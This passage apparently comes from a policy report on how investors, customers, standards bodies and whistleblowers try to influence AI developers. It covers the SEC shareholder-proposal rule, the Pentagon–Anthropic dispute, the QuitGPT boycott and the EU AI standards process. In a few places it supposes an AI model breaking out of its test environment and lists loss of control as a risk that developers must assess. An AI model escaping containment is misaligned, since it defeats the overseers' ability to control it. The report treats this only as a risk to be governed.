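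On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether the company must print investors' proposals. The SEC argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that Congress never gave it the authority to make the rule. It also says that investors use the rule to influence companies in ways that have little to do with the rule's original purpose, that the rule forces the SEC to interpret state law, and that the rule has kept states and companies from developing their own arrangements.

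A second change would make it harder for investors to get around the loss of the rule by raising proposals at the meeting itself. Most shareholders vote by proxy, authorising the company's representatives to vote for them. Under the change, management could use a shareholder's proxy to vote against a proposal that wasn't on the company's voting card, unless that shareholder had ticked a box to prevent this.

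James McRitchie, a veteran filer of shareholder proposals, objects that silence would count as consent. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) also attacks the SEC's economic case for abolishing the shareholder-proposal rule. The agency estimates that abolition would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of keeping the rule. McRitchie describes proposals as a cheap early-warning system and cites research in which share prices rose about 1.3 percent when a governance proposal passed.

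That research is a poor guide to the value of AI proposals because they don't pass and mostly ask for reports. McRitchie's complaint that the benefits were left out is more persuasive. If one proposal in a thousand alerted a board to a problem that would have cost $100 million, the average proposal would be worth $100,000, twice the SEC's estimate of its cost. Nobody has measured how often that happens with AI.

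The SEC stopped taking comments on 20 November and could vote on a final rule before the 2027 season. Some companies may keep the old system voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the training-data proposal at Alphabet, had requested this commitment in a proposal and won it in a settlement, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). The group has filed similar proposals at Procter & Gamble and Oracle.

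Microsoft's promise is the clearest concession shareholders have won from any of these AI companies through a resolution, and it came without a vote. It remains grade 1 until Microsoft prints a proposal it could otherwise have left out. It also concerns how shareholders make demands, not how Microsoft builds or sells AI.

### Catastrophic risk and the new share offerings

None of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis, Mishra or Zepralka and colleagues describe is mainly about catastrophic risk. Investors asked about misinformation, personal data, electricity, jobs and military customers. The closest was probably the proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee. It warned of unforeseen risks to the human rights of billions of people but didn't mention dangerous capabilities or containment, and it won less than 4 percent of the vote.

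Large investors would have a financial reason to ask about such risks. A pension fund that owns a small part of almost every public company can't escape a disaster by selling one developer's shares. It might reasonably want Alphabet to delay a dangerous model even if the delay helped a competitor, because it probably owns shares in the competitor too. Alphabet's founders, by contrast, have much more of their wealth in a single business.

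Investors have been able to file resolutions on AI at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but not at OpenAI or Anthropic, because Rule 14a-8, the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals, covers only public companies. Anthropic has since filed a registration statement, a step towards a public listing, and SpaceX had filed for a share offering by June.

If Anthropic went public, filing a resolution there still wouldn't be easy. Someone who bought shares on the first day would have to hold them for a year before filing, and by then the federal rule on shareholder resolutions might be gone. Employees and early investors could qualify sooner if their shares carry votes.

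Anthropic also has an unusual way of choosing its directors. Under the structure it described in 2023, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to help it balance profit against its mission of developing AI safely. If that arrangement survives the listing, outside shareholders won't be able to replace most of the directors, however many votes they have. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Investors who want the company to spend less on safety could use that power as easily as those who want it to spend more, so campaigners may end up defending the trust against other shareholders.

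Lawsuits could become a more useful lever than resolutions. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so shareholders can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. To sue, they need to own at least 2 percent of the shares while the company is private, but only $2 million worth once it is listed. If Anthropic were worth $500 billion, listing would lower the minimum stake from $10 billion to $2 million, which a group of religious investors could afford.

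Such a suit would still be hard to win. Delaware judges generally accept a decision that informed directors made without a personal conflict, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A board that ignored repeated warnings about a dangerous test would be easier to challenge than one that weighed the warnings and went ahead. The Detroit and Bucks County funds used board documents to build their case and obtained their settlement without a trial.

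SpaceX would be harder to influence by either route. Elon Musk has long controlled most of its votes, and if he keeps a majority, outside investors will be unable to outvote him, the same problem they face at Alphabet. SpaceX is also incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies require anyone filing a proposal to own $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the company, and to seek support from the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Another law lets them set a minimum stake of up to 3 percent for shareholders bringing derivative suits, which could mean $30 billion of shares in a company worth $1 trillion.

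## What happens when campaigners target an AI company's customers?

Campaigners who can't outvote a founder can target the company's customers instead. They can press a public body to stop buying a product, or ask individuals to cancel their subscriptions. One official can end a contract worth millions, and campaigners can cite the public body's purchasing rules, but the official may work for a government that likes the product. Subscribers can cancel in a minute without anyone's permission, but a few thousand cancellations have little effect on a company with about a billion users.

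### Amazon's face recognition and the police

Rekognition, an Amazon cloud service, can compare a face in a photograph with a stored collection of faces. In May 2018 the ACLU published emails showing that Amazon was marketing it to police. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had loaded about 300,000 mugshots into the system and was paying a few dollars a month. Dozens of civil rights groups asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments, and some Amazon investors and employees made similar requests.

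That July the ACLU of Northern California built a database of 25,000 arrest photos and used the service to search it for all 535 members of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent, with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up 39 percent of the false matches but only about 20 percent of Congress.

Amazon objected to the ACLU's settings. Rekognition gives each possible match a similarity score, and the user sets the minimum score that counts as a match. The ACLU had used the default, 80 percent. Amazon said police should use at least 95 percent, and later recommended 99. It ran its own search for members of Congress among more than 850,000 faces at 99 percent and reported no false matches.

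A higher threshold removes false matches, though it also misses some real ones. But Amazon's objection was a good answer to the ACLU only if police followed the advice, and Amazon didn't require them to. The Washington County sheriff's office told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it set no threshold. At the ACLU's error rate, a police force that ran 1,000 searches for people who weren't in its database would get about 50 false leads.

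Amazon went on selling face recognition to police for two years. Orlando dropped its trial of the system, Rekognition, in 2019, but the city blamed a lack of equipment and bandwidth. On 10 June 2020, 16 days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition. It said this might give Congress time to write rules. Congress did not pass any, and in 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

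In January 2024, after the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition, Amazon said it had not relaxed its moratorium on police use. The moratorium covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. Rekognition's other features remain available.

The moratorium is grade 2, with moderate attribution to the campaign. IBM had announced its exit from general-purpose face recognition two days before Amazon's moratorium, and one day after it Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police. The protests over Floyd's murder best explain why three companies acted within a week. But the campaigners had spent two years gathering evidence and repeating a specific demand, which gave Amazon an obvious concession to make, though it can still withdraw that concession at any time.

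### The letters about Grok

Public Citizen's campaign against xAI's chatbot, Grok, targeted a customer, the US government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI, and the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates deals on their behalf. By August 2025 xAI had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and a place in the GSA's purchasing catalogue.

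On 28 August more than 30 groups, led by Public Citizen and the racial justice organisation Color of Change, asked the OMB to keep Grok out of federal agencies. Most opposed much of President Trump's agenda (Axios, 2025), but they based their case on his executive order against "woke AI", arguing that Grok was ideologically biased. According to Public Citizen's *New Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*, they also objected that Grok had no safety testing. They cited OMB guidance under which agencies must stop using an AI system if they can't properly reduce its risks.

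The groups weakened this argument by also saying, in a passage quoted by FedScoop, that the government should trust no large language model until Congress passes robust legislation. An official who agreed would have had to drop every supplier of these models, not just xAI.

The GSA instead signed a government-wide agreement for Grok. Agencies can use it to buy the chatbot through March 2027, according to a campaign press release on Common Dreams. The coalition protested again in October with Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). Public Citizen said the OMB had answered neither letter, according to a news report republished by MEXC. Public Citizen (2026) added sexually exploitative outputs to its list of Grok's failures in another letter that February, but the government kept the agreement.

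The letters to the OMB are grade 0. The OMB could ignore them without consequence, whereas California's attorney general had to respond to the coalition that petitioned him over OpenAI because of the procedure it used. A consumer group can't formally protest the award of a federal contract it never bid for, as a losing bidder can.

### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

While Public Citizen was asking the government to be more careful about AI, the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September 2025 it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the company's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon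 Label* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those two restrictions removed as well, and on 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

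Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also said current models are too unreliable to run weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He said the threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security.

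On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and on 6 March his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

#### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon can still choose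 another supplier, because Lin objected to the punishment outside the contract (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no switch to turn Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

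Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

For now, Anthropic can't sell to the Pentagon, and defence contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors could still use Claude in other work and that other federal agencies could keep working with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured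 the executive.

The Pentagon isn't part of civil society, but its dealings with Anthropic show how much a large buyer can get. In 2025 Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, a grade 2 change on the same scale, and the Pentagon's demand clearly caused it. The Pentagon's later threats didn't get Anthropic to drop the remaining two restrictions, but they created an opening for a competitor.

### The ChatGPT boycott

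Hours after Anthropic lost its contract, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Many people first heard of the QuitGPT boycott that weekend, but its organisers had been asking people to leave ChatGPT for weeks. The Contentious Politics of AI Network listed the boycott's launch among its winter entries and gave political donations as the reason. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group supporting Trump.

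The organisers also wanted to deter companies from helping with immigration enforcement. On a copy of the QuitGPT website, they wrote about making "an example of ChatGPT" and pushing OpenAI "over the edge". These aims are closer to punishment than to bargaining, and a boycott puts more pressure on managers if they know what would end it.

#### How many people left?

The organisers claimed that more than 2.5 million people had joined the boycott of ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* says the total combines website pledges, social media shares and app usage data. A note on the copied website defines taking action as joining on the site or sharing the campaign on social media, so someone who shared a post but kept a paid subscription would count.

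App data give a better idea of what users did. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower for the days around the deal:

| Measure of ChatGPT use | Change |
|---|---|
| US uninstalls, 28 February | up 295% on the previous day |
| US downloads, 28 February | down 13% on the previous day |
| US daily app users, 28 February | down 13% on the previous day |
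| US daily app users, 1 March | down 2% on the previous week |
| US website visits, 1 March | down 17% on the previous week |
| Worldwide daily app users, 2 March | up 3% on the previous day |

The 295 percent rise reported in headlines is a poor guide to how many people left. It means that almost four times as many people removed the app as on the day before, but Lee gives no number for either day. If one user in 1,000 normally removed it each day, the rise would have taken that to about four in 1,000. The weekly comparisons are more useful because they partly allow for people using ChatGPT less at weekends. They show a small fall in app users and a larger one in website visits. Sensor Tower's figures stop at 3 March, too early to show whether people stayed away.

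ChatGPT was also losing market share before the boycott, as Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. Its share of the US mobile chatbot market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. The same commentary calls the boycott a "rounding error" in OpenAI's business and puts 10 million weekly users at about 1 percent of ChatGPT's total. By that measure, OpenAI would have lost about a quarter of 1 percent of its users even if all 2.5 million people had left.

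Relative to its size, Anthropic gained more than OpenAI lost. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on 27 February and another 25 percent the next day. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, but customers had rewarded Anthropic financially for keeping its restrictions, a result boycotts rarely achieve.

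#### The change to OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced new contract terms on 2 March, two days after the uninstalls surged. The original terms allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new wording, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the models to spy on Americans inside the United States. It also covers personal information that the government buys, such as the location, browsing and financial data sold by brokers, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes the old wording would have left out. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the models.

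The new wording is a real improvement, but it has obvious gaps. "Intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon calls accidental, and the clause begins "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what is already illegal. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages had raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. The terms on autonomous weapons didn't change, and they require human control only where law or Pentagon policy already does. OpenAI says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud under the agreement.

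The amendment is grade 2. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but neither OpenAI's users nor the people under surveillance can enforce the new clause. Axios reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not yet signed it.

The public reaction very probably caused the change. Sam Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the contract, and told staff that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording left legitimate questions unanswered. It is harder to say how much customers contributed. The Decoder credits both cancellations and criticism from OpenAI's employees, and neither Altman nor Brown mentioned lost subscriptions in those remarks. The evidence that departing users influenced the change is moderate, but the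 evidence that QuitGPT did so as an organisation is weak, because many of those users were probably reacting to the news. The amendment did not address the donations or the immigration enforcement that had prompted the boycott.

### Could a buyer demand safer development?

None of the buyers in these disputes made frontier safety practices a condition of contract. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon comes closest, because it cites a military directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before use. But those tests check whether a weapon works as intended, not whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon or break out of a test environment. OpenAI chose and controls the agreement's other safeguards, such as its filters and the presence of its engineers. The OMB guidance that Public Citizen cited also doesn't address how companies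 should build AI systems, since it covers when agencies should stop using them.

Buyers have little reason of their own to ask for more safety. They pay for a model that works, and most victims of a catastrophe would be people with no part in the contract. A customer that insisted on a delay for further testing would also get the new model later than its competitors.

A contract could still fill a gap in SB 53, which only California's attorney general can enforce. A state university could require its supplier to follow its own safety framework, let outside experts test each new model, and report any containment failure within three days. If the supplier broke these promises, the university could withhold payment or cancel the contract. The duty would be grade 3, and campaigners would have to persuade the university rather than the developer.

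The size of the contract would limit what the university could ask for. If the developer makes $4 million a year in profit from the contract, it should accept outside tests that cost $2 million, but not a month's delay that costs $500 million. The delay would be worthwhile only if 125 such customers acted together.

State and local governments have some legal freedom to use their purchasing to put pressure on AI developers. The US Supreme Court held in 1993 that a state acting as an ordinary buyer can set terms that federal law would bar it from imposing as a regulator. In 1986, however, the Court had struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the rule's purpose was to punish them. A state would therefore be legally safer setting conditions on the model it is buying than refusing to buy from a developer because of its conduct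 elsewhere.

Federal purchasing has been moving the other way. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and the September ruling strengthened his position. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The case concerned restrictions on use, not safety testing, but the judges held that good intentions are no defence. The Pentagon might therefore also label a developer a supply-chain risk for reserving the right to withdraw a model after a failed safety test.

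## Does a seat in standards bodies give civil society influence?

A European technical standard can set terms for every company that sells a type of product in the EU, while a purchasing condition covers only one contract. The AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves most of the detail to standards bodies. Companies can comply in other ways, but those that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply, so the people who write the standard decide much of what the law means in practice.

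The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards for high-risk AI. They had set up a committee for AI standards, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in 2021. Consumer groups and trade unions have seats on it but no vote.

### How the committee writes a standard

Experts in five working groups draft the text by consensus. An editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider. The draft on risk management alone drew more than 400 such requests, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps produce.

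The draft then goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, but only the national standards bodies vote. A draft needs the support of enough countries, with enough of the total population between them. Under the normal procedure, a second, formal vote follows. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance begins only at that point.

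Each national body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of domestic members, who usually pay to join. A nonprofit that wants a say in the vote has to join a mirror committee and persuade the other members. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has done this, and its staff attended the parent committee's November 2025 meeting as part of national delegations.

EU law also reserves a place for four organisations, which represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS). They can attend meetings, propose wording and comment on drafts. The European Commission described how they use these rights in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work. ETUC leads a task group on widening participation, and SBS runs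 the working group on risk and quality management.

The EU pays for much of this. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, but that money has to cover their work on all kinds of standards.

### Who is in the room?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others from posts and conference profiles. They found 143:

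| Members found | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The researchers also couldn't confirm every claim of membership. The list may overstate the consultants' share, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a seat than a civil servant does, though the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

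The Commission disputes that industry dominates the committee. It cites a survey by the committee's task group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered and that the respondents may not be representative.

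Both figures could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory found 65 people outside companies and consultancies, or 45 percent. If at least seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent in the survey, adding them to the 65 would produce a majority. The dispute would then be about whether a consultant with undisclosed clients counts as independent.

The national committees matter more for the vote, and the evidence that industry dominates them is stronger because some publish their membership. Companies hold more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society has 4 percent of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. A multinational can also join the national committee in every country where it has an office. One unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries make the same point, then realising that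 "they all have the same line manager".

Membership numbers are a poor measure of who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A nonprofit that pays one capable expert to draft full time could therefore have far more influence than its single seat suggests, at least until the standards go to a vote.

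### What counts as a risk

The longest dispute over wording was about "risk". Large US technology companies wanted the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a company finds that its hiring software rejects disabled applicants more often than equally qualified applicants without disabilities. If risk means risk to the organisation, managers could weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the profit from an early launch. The Act requires them to address the harm to disabled applicants, however profitable the product is.

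The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The committee eventually agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's requirement for quality management. The committee wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for use with the Act.

This outcome matched the position civil society favoured, but the evidence that civil society caused it is weak. Civil society's experts could cite the wording of the Act, and a harmonised standard is of little use to anyone if the Commission won't accept it. The Commission's power to refuse a standard probably mattered more than the nonprofits' seats.

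The draft standard on risk management covers fundamental rights and the needs of vulnerable people, a subject ANEC has campaigned on. However, the Act already requires providers to consider the effects of their systems on children and other vulnerable groups, so the standard would probably have included similar wording anyway.

Even a well-worded standard may not make a product safe. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A company might do every required bias check and still sell a biased system.

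### Late standards and postponed duties

The draft of EN 18286 drew 1,288 comments and then failed its first vote in January 2026, because the countries in favour were too few and represented too little of the population. CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission must still approve the standard before companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements.

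Other standards were further behind. By February 2026 the drafts on risk management and human oversight had gone to the Commission for a check before public enquiry, and the draft on accuracy was about to follow. The committee aimed to send its drafts on bias and data quality by 15 June.

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until standards and other support were ready. EU lawmakers instead settled on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

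Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the work because those companies prefer international standards. The Commission blames the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. Whatever the cause, late standards gave companies a good argument for postponing the law, so a participant who wanted weaker rules could gain from delay as well as from weak wording.

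Speeding up the standards work also has drawbacks for civil society. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including fewer stages before publication and a small group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could damage consensus. That would hurt groups without a vote most, because their influence depends on other members having to answer their objections.

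### A complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory also tried to change the process from outside, complaining to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal force behind closed doors. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

The group could cite two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and in 2024 that the public has a right to see them. The Commission replied that this right begins only when it cites a finished standard in the Official Journal. It argued that publishing drafts and minutes earlier would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also said that rules against conflicts of interest, like those for its own expert groups,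 would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. Her letter in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants. But on 25 November 2026 she found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to press for more openness and made suggestions, which it is free to reject.

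The complaint produced disclosure, which is grade 1. In its reply, the Commission disclosed, for example, that seven of its officials follow the committee and that it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory has not obtained the membership list or the minutes, so its main demands remain at grade 0.

New legislation may go further. In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's 2012 regulation on standards. Adach notes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) that the plan includes new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. It would also cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" as a back-up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

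Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the researchers Yeung and Shaw recommend them for digital products that cause serious political disagreement. Companies would still lobby, but they would lobby a public institution that has to answer requests for documents. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications for AI, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

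### The Code of Practice

The standards on high-risk systems barely cover frontier safety practices. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers them much more directly, because it describes how developers can meet the Act's duties for their most capable models. The Code is not a harmonised standard, and CEN and CENELEC did not write it.

The Commission's AI Office ran the drafting and appointed independent chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions at the start. Nonprofits and developers could both comment on drafts and attend large meetings, but developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

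Developers had better access, but the chairs wrote the text, and the first draft appeared in November 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory had predicted that developers would do most of the drafting. JTC 21, by contrast, often starts from international standards that company employees have edited. Of the seven international standards on its work programme with a named editor, six had an editor from a company.

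#### What changed between the drafts

Groups concerned with discrimination lost an important clause. An earlier draft made large-scale illegal discrimination one of the systemic risks that every developer of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that were optional for developers to consider. The final version of July 2025 names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, which partly makes up for the lost clause. But a developer that decides discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model doesn't have to assess it further.

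Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the talks in March 2025 because the drafts neglected the threat to reliable news. After it left, the list of four still did not include that threat.

People who wanted outside testing did better. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. Google publicly objected to mandatory outside testing during the drafting, yet the final chapter requires independent external evaluators as well as internal tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

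The clause on outside testing is close to grade 3, because the Commission can enforce the duties behind it. But a company can leave the Code and try to show that another method is adequate, and no nonprofit can sue to enforce the clause. The independent chairs clearly deserve much of the credit for the clause. The evidence that nonprofits influenced it is weaker, because many of the experts consulted, including the chairs, already supported outside testing. Civil society also did not win full public access to the results. Developers send their detailed reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only if doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risks.

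#### Who signed

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta still has to meet the Act's duties, but it can do so without the clauses that nonprofits had spent months arguing over.

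### The American consortium

The US equivalent offered even less leverage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including the main frontier developers and nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Members offered expertise for NIST's guidance on testing and managing risk, but they had no vote on the guidance, and companies did not have to follow it.

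The consortium's priorities changed with the government. In early 2025 NIST sent members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre has continued to test models through separate agreements with developers. These agreements give the companies a direct relationship with the government, which the nonprofits did not get from consortium membership.

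### Is it worth taking part?

The best reason to join a standards body is that a technical text is easiest to change while it is still being drafted. A representative who knows the subject can catch a bad definition before a vote settles it. Participants also see drafts that the public can't, and can warn other groups what to look for in the public enquiry. ETUC does some of this through a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, within the confidentiality rules.

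Taking part in standards bodies is time-consuming for a small organisation. One nonprofit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described collecting feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. Groups that can't also follow the international committees may find that companies have settled the wording there before the European discussion begins.

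Civil society groups can also make a lopsided process look fair by taking part in it. When Corporate Europe Observatory complained, the Commission cited the positions held by ETUC and ANEC as evidence that the process was inclusive. The Ombudsman cleared the Commission, and noted in the decision the Commission's efforts to increase civil society's participation. But if those groups had stayed away, the Commission would still have needed standards, and the companies would have faced fewer objections.

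A seat is probably worthwhile for a group with expertise when the finished text will have legal force and the institution that must approve it shares the group's aims. Both conditions held in the dispute over risk, but neither held for long at NIST. A group without technical staff would do better to comment in the public enquiry and lobby the Commission and its own national standards body.

The next dispute could concern frontier models directly. The AI Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is available. If CEN and CENELEC write that standard, the clause on outside testing will be open to negotiation again, in a process where national standards bodies have a vote but civil society's official representatives do not.

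## What has support for whistleblowers achieved?

A rule requiring outside tests does little good if nobody outside the company can find out whether managers obeyed it. The people who know that a team skipped a test, or that a model got out of its test environment, mostly work for the developer. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. Civil society groups can pay for whistleblowers' lawyers, expose gagging contracts and lobby for legal protections.

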